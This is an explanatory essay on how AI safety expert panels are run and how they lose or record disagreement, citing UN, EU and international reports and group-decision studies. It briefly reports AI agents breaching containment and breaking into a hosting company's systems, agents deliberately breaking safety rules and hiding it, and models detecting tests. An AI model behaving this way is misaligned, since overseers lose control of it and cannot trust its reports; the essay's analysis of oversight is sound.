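# Structuring AI safety advisory panels to surface disagreement: devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry, Delphi and consensus

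## What an expert panel is asked to do, and four ways to run one

An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a government, an international body or a company brings together to answer a question its own staff cannot settle. Medicines regulators have long used panels to weigh the results of drug trials, but the practice is newer in artificial intelligence (AI). The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, and the European Union has had one since June 2026 to help enforce the AI Act, its main law on the technology.

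Much of these panels' work concerns AI safety, meaning how AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse or by escaping human control, and what would prevent it. Experts disagree on both. The convener, the person or office that sets up the panel, can organise the work in several ways, and the choice affects how much of the disagreement reaches readers of the advice.

### Why decision-makers use panels, and why AI is a hard case

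Officials turn to panels first of all because they lack the knowledge to decide alone. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, do not have the expertise to assess the most capable models. When it released the report, the United Nations (2026) added that governments are making major decisions about AI under great uncertainty. A panel also gives more authority to a decision that somebody will contest, and it can help an inspector ask better questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members contributed to the questions the Commission's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment.

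A panel on AI risk has much less evidence to examine than a panel on a new drug, which can look at what happened to the patients in the trial. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found ample documentation of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. For catastrophes, there is no series of past events from which to compute a rate. Laboratory tests fill the gap only in part, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

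AI also advances while a panel is working. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of more than 330 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In April and May 2026 it asked them how long a software task, measured in the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, against 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The tests used to measure AI also become too easy as models improve. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that even its enlarged set held relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

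Experts often have a stake in the questions they are asked. Many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that build them; Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. Others have argued in public for years that the danger is grave, or that it is overblown, and changing their minds would hurt their reputations. Having a stake doesn't make a person's judgement wrong, and a convener who excluded everyone with one would also lose much of the knowledge.

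### Evidence, forecast, recommendation

Conveners ask panels for three different things, and often run them together in one sentence.

An assessment of evidence sets out what researchers know and how well they know it. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts guided and which makes no specific policy recommendations. A typical finding is that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This finding describes the test results without giving the probability of an attack or settling what a government should do.

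A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a given date. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for solving. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A solution counts only once the Clay Institute recognises it, which takes at least two years after publication, so a proof published during 2026 could count towards the 2030 figure but not the 2027 one.

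A recommendation tells the client what to do. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They advised that lower-risk uses of AI may advance faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones need stronger testing and human oversight. Evidence alone cannot produce this advice. It also requires a judgment about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, so two advisers who agree on every fact and probability can still disagree about what to recommend.

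The question "Is this model safe enough to release?" contains all three. One member may vote no because she distrusts the tests, another because he expects misuse, and a third because she accepts the others' estimates and finds the risk intolerable. Their votes look like agreement, but the client does not learn which worry to address. Forecasters can also interpret the same question differently. LEAP's high forecasters tended to read "substantially assist" broadly and its low forecasters narrowly, so part of the gap came from the wording.

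### Four formats

Suppose a government asks an expert panel whether companies should have to submit their most capable models to outside testers before release. The convener could run the panel in any of four formats.

In a consensus format, members discuss until they can all accept one text or answer, and no member has to argue a side. Usually someone writes a draft, the others object, and the drafter changes the wording until the objections stop. For example, "all models" might become "models above a threshold that the regulator should define".

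Devil's advocacy requires an existing proposal. The chair assigns a member or a subgroup to criticise it. They might argue that there are too few testers, that the tests miss dangerous behaviour, or that companies will train their models to pass. The critics need not believe their own objections or offer an alternative. After hearing the criticisms, the panel keeps, revises or drops the proposal.

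Dialectical inquiry requires a rival plan. One subgroup might assume that outside tests can detect dangerous abilities and so design a licensing scheme. The other might assume that they cannot and design rules on liability and incident reporting. The subgroups debate both their assumptions and their plans, and then the whole panel decides. A Macmillan textbook distinguishes dialectical inquiry from devil's advocacy by what the critics produce, which is "countersolutions" rather than counterarguments.

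The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, can be run without a meeting. Members answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organiser sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again, for several rounds. For example, each member might estimate the chance that outside testing would catch a dangerous ability, then learn that colleagues' estimates ranged from 15% to 80%, and why. Many organisers stop when the answers converge, but the procedure doesn't require convergence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review that found 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI.

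### What "good advice" can mean

Ideally, researchers would judge advice by comparing outcomes for those who follow it and those who do not. They can rarely do this, so they measure something easier to observe, and their choice of measure strongly affects how far their findings apply to AI.

When a question has a true answer, researchers can measure a group's error. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes an experiment by Sniezek and Henry (1989), who gave groups of five undergraduates 14 months of sales figures from a campus shop and asked them to predict the next month's sales. The score was the absolute percentage error, so a group that predicted 110 sales when the shop made 100 was 10% off. To see whether discussion helped, the experimenters compared this error with that of the simple average of the members' first estimates. The test is clean, but a shop with 14 months of records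 is much easier to forecast than a technology without precedent.

Another kind of experiment tests whether a group uses what its members know. In a hidden profile, the task in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, each member has a clue that no one else has and that the group needs to find the best option. For example, one panellist might know that a model behaved differently when it detected a test, another that a safeguard was off during the main trial, and a third that an earlier version leaked data. Knowing only their own fact, each might find the model acceptable. Experimenters can record whether the group makes the right choice and how many of the private facts members mention.

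The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a forecaster with a record of high accuracy, gave AI a 40% chance on the Millennium question for 2030; the median expert gave about 20%. If the event happens, Mayland scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and the median expert (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it does not, the scores are 0.16 and 0.04. Judging who forecasts better requires an average score over many questions.

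Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events to which a panel gives 20% should occur. Calibration is necessary, but it is a fairly weak requirement. If one in five of some class of events happens, a panel that answers "20%" every time is perfectly calibrated but tells its client nothing about which ones to prepare for. Its average Brier score would be 0.16, and a panel that could tell the cases apart would get a lower, and therefore better, score.

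Business plans have no answer key, so experimenters usually ask judges to rate them. Many experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry measure only this rated quality. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, objected that an influential 1986 comparison had relied on judges, and that the field had done too little to test measured outcomes. This is a real problem because a format that makes people write down assumptions and objections will tend to produce a document that looks thorough, and a judge may reward it for looking thorough.

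Chanin and Simko tried to solve this with a computer business game, comparing how much the groups spent on plant and on research. But spending is not an outcome either; they treated higher spending as a sign of better long-term planning without showing that it led to better results. Who takes part also matters. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since Mason's pioneering one of 1969, and notes that the experiments mostly used students while the case and field studies followed practising managers. Exceptions include the laboratory study of middle managers by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*.

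Experimenters also ask members how satisfied they were. Satisfaction matters for a standing panel, whose members must want to come back, but it is poor evidence that the advice is good. A group can be content because it reasoned well or because nobody raised anything awkward. The findings also conflict. Chanin and Simko's participants preferred devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry to consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result.

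### When advice is reliable

A panel's advice is reliable if its stated confidence matches the outcomes and another equally competent panel, given the same question, would give much the same advice. For the gravest AI risks, the outcomes may come too late to be useful, so the practical check is to compare panels.

Around 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts to suppose that machines had matched humans in most professions, and to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of that point. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later posting of the survey, reports a median of 50% among the most-cited AI researchers, 55% among members of a Greek AI association, 60% at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 90% at conferences on artificial general intelligence. The median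 across all respondents was 75%, which matched none of the four groups' medians. The answers are too old to tell us much about AI today, but they show that a convener who had invited only one of these groups would have reported its median in good faith, with no sign that the choice of group had largely determined it.

Agreement between two panels is weaker evidence if both rely on the same few sources. In LEAP, many of the high forecasts on the Millennium question relied on one remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to a solution. Low forecasters mostly ignored the remark or discounted it as company talk. A second panel of people who trusted it would have agreed with the first without adding any information.

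### One answer, and what it can hide

Decision-makers have good reasons to want a single answer from a panel. A regulator has to set one threshold. A minister who receives nine opinions can pick the convenient one and call it expert advice, and a company with a stake in the decision can cite the disagreement as grounds for delay. Members who have to agree on a text also have to address each other's arguments, which they could avoid if they only listed their opinions.

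But a single answer can leave out what the client most needs to know, such as how much the experts disagree. LEAP's median for 2030 was 20%, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. The median would also have been 20% if every expert had given that answer, but the client would have been in a very different situation.

Whether the difference matters depends, I think it is fair to say, on what the client can still do.

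A minister who must decide today and accepts the pooled figure as the best available estimate needs little else, but one who can wait, pay for another test or choose an easily reversed measure also needs to know that the panel was split. The split suggests that some fact or argument could still change the estimate.

The worst case is manufactured consensus, in which a panel reports stronger agreement than its members' private views support. Suppose the members privately put the chance of a serious accident anywhere between 1% and 30%, and all sign the sentence "the risk is low but not negligible". Each can honestly read the sentence as their own view, but the client sees many experts in agreement and takes them for many independent confirmations.

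Honest consensus, in which members change their minds because the arguments persuade them, can end in exactly the same sentence. Readers cannot tell the two apart from a general disclaimer, such as the UN panel's statement that its report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. They would have to compare the text with what the members thought before the discussion, and a convener who did not collect those views at the start cannot reconstruct them afterwards.

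## How current AI panels handle disagreement

Three international expert groups now advise governments on AI: the UN panel, the team behind the *International AI Safety Report*, and the European Union's scientific panel. Their written rules for settling disputes differ considerably, and so does the amount of disagreement they publish.

### The UN panel's members and rules

The UN panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, began with an open call in autumn 2025 that drew more than 2,600 applications. The Secretary-General nominated 40 people, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. The members elected the computer scientist Yoshua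 Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

All forty are authors of the preliminary report of July 2026. They had about three months to write it, and met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with the drafting and answered to the panel on content. The United Nations report also lists nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, such as its human rights office, but does not describe their work.

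It is harder to establish how the members settled arguments over the text, for reasons Oweke gives in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and passed a vague resolution instead. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules of procedure as well as apply them, whereas governments set the rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The FAQ covers the selection of members and the role of the Secretariat at some length, but not voting or what members can do if they object to a passage.

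Before the UN created its scientific panel on AI, an Oxford proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), provided for notes of dissenting opinions. It also recommended that an advisory council approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The panel's founding resolution did not settle either point.

### What the July report shows of disagreement

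The panel's mandate is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". A disclaimer at the front of the report describes the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably "unanimous" was meant). The chapters record several disputes among outside researchers, but the report contains no vote counts or minority statements from the members.

One disagreement concerns elections. The panel describes voice clones that urged voters to stay at home, and a Romanian presidential election that the country's Constitutional Court annulled over digital interference. It reports that some experts regard such cases as interference made possible by AI and that others contest that description, but it does not say how many experts hold each view or why the doubters disagree. It then concludes that the examples "may point to a recurring pattern", which is closer to the first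 view.

The panel does better with economic forecasts. It cites one estimate that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) over ten years, others that put gross domestic product 5% to 7% higher over the same period, and a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. It then uses a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters to show that the disagreement is mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI rather than whether AI will advance. This is useful to a finance minister because it suggests watching employment data more closely than AI test scores.

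The main text presents the survey's median of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote describes it as total factor productivity growth, which would include growth from every other cause. If the footnote is right, the median can't be compared with the under-1% estimate, and part of the apparent disagreement comes from treating different quantities as the same.

The panel sometimes explains a conflict away. It cites American data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, and the panel reports the Danish result without a breakdown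 by age, so the two studies may not conflict. Later, the panel is more cautious and writes that current research allows no clear conclusion about labour markets.

The panel reports no range of views on loss of control, probably the most disputed question in the field. It gives reasons for concern, including agents that break their instructions and oversight methods that miss deception, and warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members could endorse that wording even if their estimates of the risk differed widely.

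The report ends with a list of seven areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how much AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic. The list is useful, but it doesn't show where members have reached conflicting conclusions. A government can pay for research on questions nobody can answer, but when two groups of experts disagree and each is fairly confident, it would do better to ask what evidence would change either group's mind.

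### The criticism from Umeå

Researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden responded within days. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had produced a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreement. They expect forty experts from many disciplines and regions to disagree, and think such a panel is valuable because it can show where they do. Their main criticism was that the panel had not explained how it decides on content when members disagree, or how it chose and ranked its topics. They noted that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, as do the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. Readers cannot tell whether this order reflects a considered judgement or who was on the panel.

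They made five proposals. Three of them the panel could adopt by itself:

- publish its method, including the threshold for consensus and the treatment of minority positions;
- publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations;
- where members do not agree, set out the competing views and the basis for each.

The other two, on conflicts of interest and on funding, would need the UN and its member states.

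"Smoothed" is somewhat too strong, given the passages on elections and the economy. Tucker and colleagues also misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". It says only that no member is "expected to" endorse every point, so some may. Publishing a full record of deliberations could also lead members to say less. But the complaint about method still holds, because readers cannot tell from the finished text which objections members raised and then dropped.

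Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses. According to the UN's published account, the panel's text needs no UN approval, which addresses another of the group's worries, whether governments can filter its findings. The account does not resolve the question about disagreement.

### A first brief on a real incident

The panel has since had to interpret a single event under time pressure. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders were gathering in New York, it released its first thematic brief as an "advance unedited version". The brief covers how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Oweke pointed out in June that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

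The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, offers two explanations. The immediate one is a lapse in basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considers more serious, is that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals that nobody set, and the agents may then break safety rules on purpose and hide it. The release presents both as findings of the whole panel, so a reader cannot tell whether some members thought the first explanation was enough.

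Outside the panel, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated the breach mainly as a fault in the model's alignment and only secondarily as a failure of corporate oversight. This is a little unfair, since the panel names poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The three also questioned the choice of case and the remedy, and again faulted the panel's "structural opacity". The emphasis matters because it affects how a government would respond. If the main cause was careless management, a government would turn to existing liability law and inspections. If it was the training method, inspections may not be enough, and the government would need to fund research or restrict some kinds of training. The panel could have set out both readings and the evidence that would distinguish them, such as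 whether agents trained in the same way behave similarly in a properly secured environment.

### The *International AI Safety Report*: the writers decide

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which the United Kingdom commissioned after its 2023 AI summit. The report also has an advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the chair and writers have full discretion over the content. A panel member who objects to a paragraph has to persuade the writers and has no vote.

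Under this arrangement, the writers state disagreement quite plainly, because they describe the state of the field and, unlike the UN panel, do not need forty people to sign off on the description. The 2026 edition notes that economists disagree about the size of AI's future effect on work. Some expect new jobs to make up for the ones that disappear, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages substantially. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported a similar split over loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention.

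Unlike the UN report, the second passage shows that informed people hold all three positions. But it doesn't indicate how many hold each one, so "some experts" could mean three people or half the field. The passages also don't show whether anyone on the advisory panel objected to the wording, so the client depends on one team's judgment of which questions are still disputed. This works well with good writers, but it offers no protection if the writers share a blind spot.

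Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. A government comparing the two panels' reports therefore can't treat the UN panel's agreement as independent confirmation. Bengio is also the only person on both the UN panel and the EU's scientific panel.

### The EU panel: votes, thresholds and silence

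The EU wrote much more detailed rules for its 60-member scientific panel. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission selects members through an open call, with one to three from each participating country where suitable candidates apply. It appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. During their two-year term, members may not work for a provider of AI models or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The UN panel is less strict. By Oweke's count, four of its 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company.

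For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the chair. These three members do the drafting and are the only ones who receive a fee. The other 57 can claim travel expenses.

This division of labour matters because the regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to include rules on voting, "including through silence procedure". The regulation does not define the term, but in European and diplomatic practice it means that the chair circulates a draft, such as a rapporteur's opinion, with a deadline, and the draft passes unless somebody objects in time. This saves a great deal of time on routine business. It also counts members as supporters whether they read the draft and agreed, had doubts but no time to write them up, or never opened the email. There may be many in the last group, because the panel pays three people to write and nobody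 else to read.

Other decisions need the support of a set number of members, which rises with the consequences. Three members can ask the chair for a public hearing with outside parties. A rapporteur can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider of general-purpose AI models if one third of the members (20 of 60) agree. A "qualified alert", which is a formal warning, needs a simple majority of 31 members. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one when it suspects that such a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission can then evaluate the model and request measures from the company, but the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, may also close the alert without acting.

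It is sensible to require fewer members to request evidence than to adopt a conclusion, because twenty members who suspect a problem can then look for facts that might convince eleven more. But the regulation lets the AI Office refuse a request it finds unnecessary or disproportionate. If a company does hand over documents, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see them, so neither the members who backed the request nor the colleagues they hoped to persuade can read them.

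The majority rule also counts all members, including those who do not vote. If 12 of the 60 take no part in the decision on an alert, 31 of the remaining 48 have to support it, or about 65%. Under a silence procedure, those 12 would count in favour. The regulation does not settle whether the panel may use silence for alerts, so how non-voters are counted depends largely on the rules the panel adopts.

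Those rules should also settle whether a member can attach a minority opinion, which the regulation neither provides for nor forbids. The regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the panel's rules, its opinions and recommendations (apart from confidential material), the members' declarations of interest and the conclusions of hearings. It does not require the Secretariat to publish vote counts or alerts that fell short of 31 votes. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' names, biographies and interests, but no rules of procedure. It also lists the subjects of a special meeting on 9 October, including incidents in which companies lost control of their models, but does not report the views members expressed.

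The panel adopts its rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the Secretariat and with the Secretariat's agreement. The AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, provides the Secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. It therefore has a say in whether a dissent can reach it as a formal document.

### A company board that prints minority views

A company that sets up an advisory council can usually keep the advice and its response private. Meta's Oversight Board is a well-documented exception, although it reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms, not the safety of AI models. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts and respond publicly to its policy recommendations, which are not binding. In February 2024 the board reviewed an altered video of President Biden, criticised Meta's rule on manipulated media as incoherent, and recommended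 labels instead of removal. Two months later Meta agreed that its approach had been too narrow and announced it would label a wider range of AI-generated content.

The board's members look for consensus and decide by majority if they can't reach it. The published decisions often summarise what a minority thought and why, without naming anyone. Few arrangements tell readers as much about a disagreement with so little trouble for the dissenters. The comparison with AI panels is limited, because the board rules on specific cases against a written policy, and it is easier to formulate a dissent about one video than about the chance of a catastrophe.

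| Body | Who picks the members | Who drafts | How disputes end | What a reader can see of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The members, with help from UN editors | The founding resolution sets no method; the July report claims "broad consensus" | Some disputes among outside researchers; no votes or minority statements |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Countries and international organisations nominate the advisory panel | The chair and the writers | The chair and the writers decide, after technical feedback | Rival expert views, without numbers; no record of objections to the text |
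| EU scientific panel | The Commission, after an open call | A rapporteur and two contributors | Votes, which may include a silence procedure; 31 of 60 for an alert | Opinions and hearing conclusions; no duty to publish votes; minority opinions an open question |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the first co-chairs chose the original members | A panel of members | Majority vote if there is no consensus | Unnamed minority views with reasons, and Meta's public reply |

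## How a panel loses dissent without anyone silencing it

Rules on votes and minority opinions protect only the objections that members raise. A panel can lose an objection much earlier, even with a fair chair and no pressure to conform. A member who knows an awkward fact may never mention it, or may set it aside after hearing how colleagues intend to vote. Even an objection that survives the meeting can disappear while the group edits the report. Researchers have studied discussions and votes closely but drafting much less.

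### Groups talk about what everyone already knows

Groups do badly at hidden profiles, which are decisions that require members to pool their private facts. Stasser and Titus (1985) explained why in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, using an example of three people choosing between two options. In an AI version, X, Y and Z must decide whether a company should release a model now or delay it. Eleven equally weighty facts bear on the choice, seven for delay and four for release. All three members know the four facts for release and one for delay. Each also knows two more facts for delay that the others don't.

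| Member | Facts known for delay | Facts known for release | Apparent balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | All four | 4 to 3 for release |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | All four | 4 to 3 for release |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | All four | 4 to 3 for release |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | All four | 7 to 4 for delay |

All three arrive in favour of release and would honestly say so in a quick poll. Discussion could correct the mistake, but it probably won't. Suppose each member has a one-in-three chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 33% chance. On average the group hears 2.8 of the four arguments for release and 2.7 of the seven for delay. The large majority of arguments for delay has disappeared, although nobody favoured either side when choosing what to mention. Stasser and Titus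 add that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which would tilt the discussion further towards release.

They tested a larger version on psychology students, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member read only two of A's good points and all of A's bad ones, though the group together had all the information. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned them that colleagues might hold different information. All seven groups that chose A included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. When the information members received favored candidate B, individual support for B rose from 61% before discussion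 to 75% after.

Later studies have found the same pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 of them in a meta-analysis and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than with full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the time on shared facts, which is a concern for panels of 40 or 60. *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same analysis, groups that pooled more of their private facts made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56, which is large for this kind of research.

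There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to an expert panel. The participants were mostly students with no reputation at stake, and the experimenters arranged the facts so that the ones everyone knew pointed to the wrong answer. On a real panel, private facts may well support what everyone already thinks. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, note that failing to share information does not always harm a group's performance. A convener cannot know in advance whether the panel's private facts support or contradict the shared view.

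Groups can also share more facts and still choose badly. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. Some groups had a facilitator, a person or a large language model, that had no facts about the cities and was there to encourage people to speak. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of groups with the AI facilitator, against 39% of unaided groups. But only 23% of the AI-assisted groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided ones, a difference that chance could explain. If the AI-assisted groups had counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. Their decisions depended most on what they heard about the city that everyone's private file had favoured. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail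 even if members exchanged every fact, because individuals discount evidence against their first preference.

A newer experiment looks more encouraging. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three a hiring task and an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. The share of groups that chose the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. But the hiring task had a clear rule, since the right candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings. Questions about AI risk are closer to the choice of a city, where groups had to weigh friendly residents against humid weather.

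Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct, and paid a bonus, only if all three members voted for the right candidate. The AI-assisted groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from turning two-to-one splits into agreement. Groups whose AI facilitator wrote to each member privately did as well as those whose facilitator addressed everyone, although they didn't disclose significantly more private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups. A convener who wants dissent on the record has reason to be cautious about a tool that makes unanimous votes more likely.

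### Later speakers follow earlier ones

The best field evidence on voting comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency can take its hardest applications to an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence, usually for a day, and then vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe. The vote doesn't bind the agency. Until 2007 members voted aloud, one after another, each giving reasons. When the chair asked a Dr Katona to start at a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one".

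In August 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting to stop later voters from following earlier ones, which economists call herding. Panel members vote by pressing electronic buttons, and they state and explain their votes only after the system has locked them.

Herding can be a sensible response to other members' votes, rather than weakness or laziness. Suppose each expert's own reading of the evidence is right 80% of the time and a drug is as likely to be good as bad. The first two members vote yes, but the third member's own reading is no. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that the drug is good by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), and the third member's reading divides them by four. That leaves odds of four to one in the drug's favour, so the third member sensibly votes yes. The agency then sees three votes to none, although the experts' own readings were two to one.

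Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated how often earlier votes sway panel members. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014, and found that panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted sequentially and 29% when they voted simultaneously. The difference could have other causes, so they built a statistical model with two types of member, those who rely only on their own judgement and those who also weigh the votes already cast. They estimated that about half of the members were of the second type, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier ones. Herd votes are much rarer than members of the second type because earlier votes usually agree with what a member already thinks, or are too evenly split to change it.

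Temporary members were more susceptible than regular members (55% against 38%). In the model, sequential voting does particularly badly when each member's private information is imprecise, as it usually is on AI risk panels.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of transcripts from 563 FDA meetings between 1999 and 2016, reports a similar fall in unanimous votes, from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after allowing for differences in products, questions and committee members. But it attributes slightly more than half of the fall to the discussion before the vote. Members who know they won't see their colleagues' votes have a stronger reason to question those colleagues beforehand. After the switch, speaking time was more equal, and the share of questions that members addressed to a named colleague rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The discussions also covered a wider range of subjects,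 measured by how widely the words in each transcript varied in meaning. This measure is rough, since a meeting can wander without anyone raising a relevant objection.

If the second study is right, better discussion may explain some of what Newham and Midjord's model attributes to herding, because the model uses votes from after 2007 to estimate how members judge for themselves. Either way, a convener should have members vote at the same moment and tell them so before the discussion starts.

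The later study also found that 8.6% (6 of 70) of the drugs recommended under sequential voting and approved by the FDA were later withdrawn for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 3.4% (5 of 145) under simultaneous voting. Committees did not become stricter after the change, recommending 72% of drugs compared with 67% before. This is rare evidence that a voting rule affects the quality of advice, but it rests on 11 withdrawn drugs, and newer drugs had had less time for problems to emerge. All committees also switched on the same day, so there is no control group to show what would have happened without the change.

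*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers meetings of a single FDA panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005, and reports that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the votes were simultaneous. Herding would suggest the opposite. However, the analysis excludes unanimous votes, where herding would be most complete. Speaking order seems to matter, but not always in the same direction.

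A chair who goes round the table asking for views is running a sequential vote, whether or not anyone calls it that.

### Seeing colleagues' views before the arguments

Panels often open with a round of opinions or circulate everyone's estimates before the meeting. This saves time but can damage the discussion. Nicholson and colleagues describe two experiments that Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt published in 2010. In one, people worked alone on a hidden profile, and some first saw invented preferences of fellow group members. Only 28% of those who saw preferences found the best option, compared with 61% of those who saw none. Seeing preferences did harm even when one of them was for the right answer. In the other experiment, real groups met face to face, and 40% of those that exchanged facts before preferences succeeded, compared with 7% of those that began with preferences.

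One likely reason a panel loses dissent is that members start to negotiate once they know where everyone stands. Stasser and Titus's results fit this. In 25 of their groups, three of the four members began with the same favourite, and 24 of those groups chose it.

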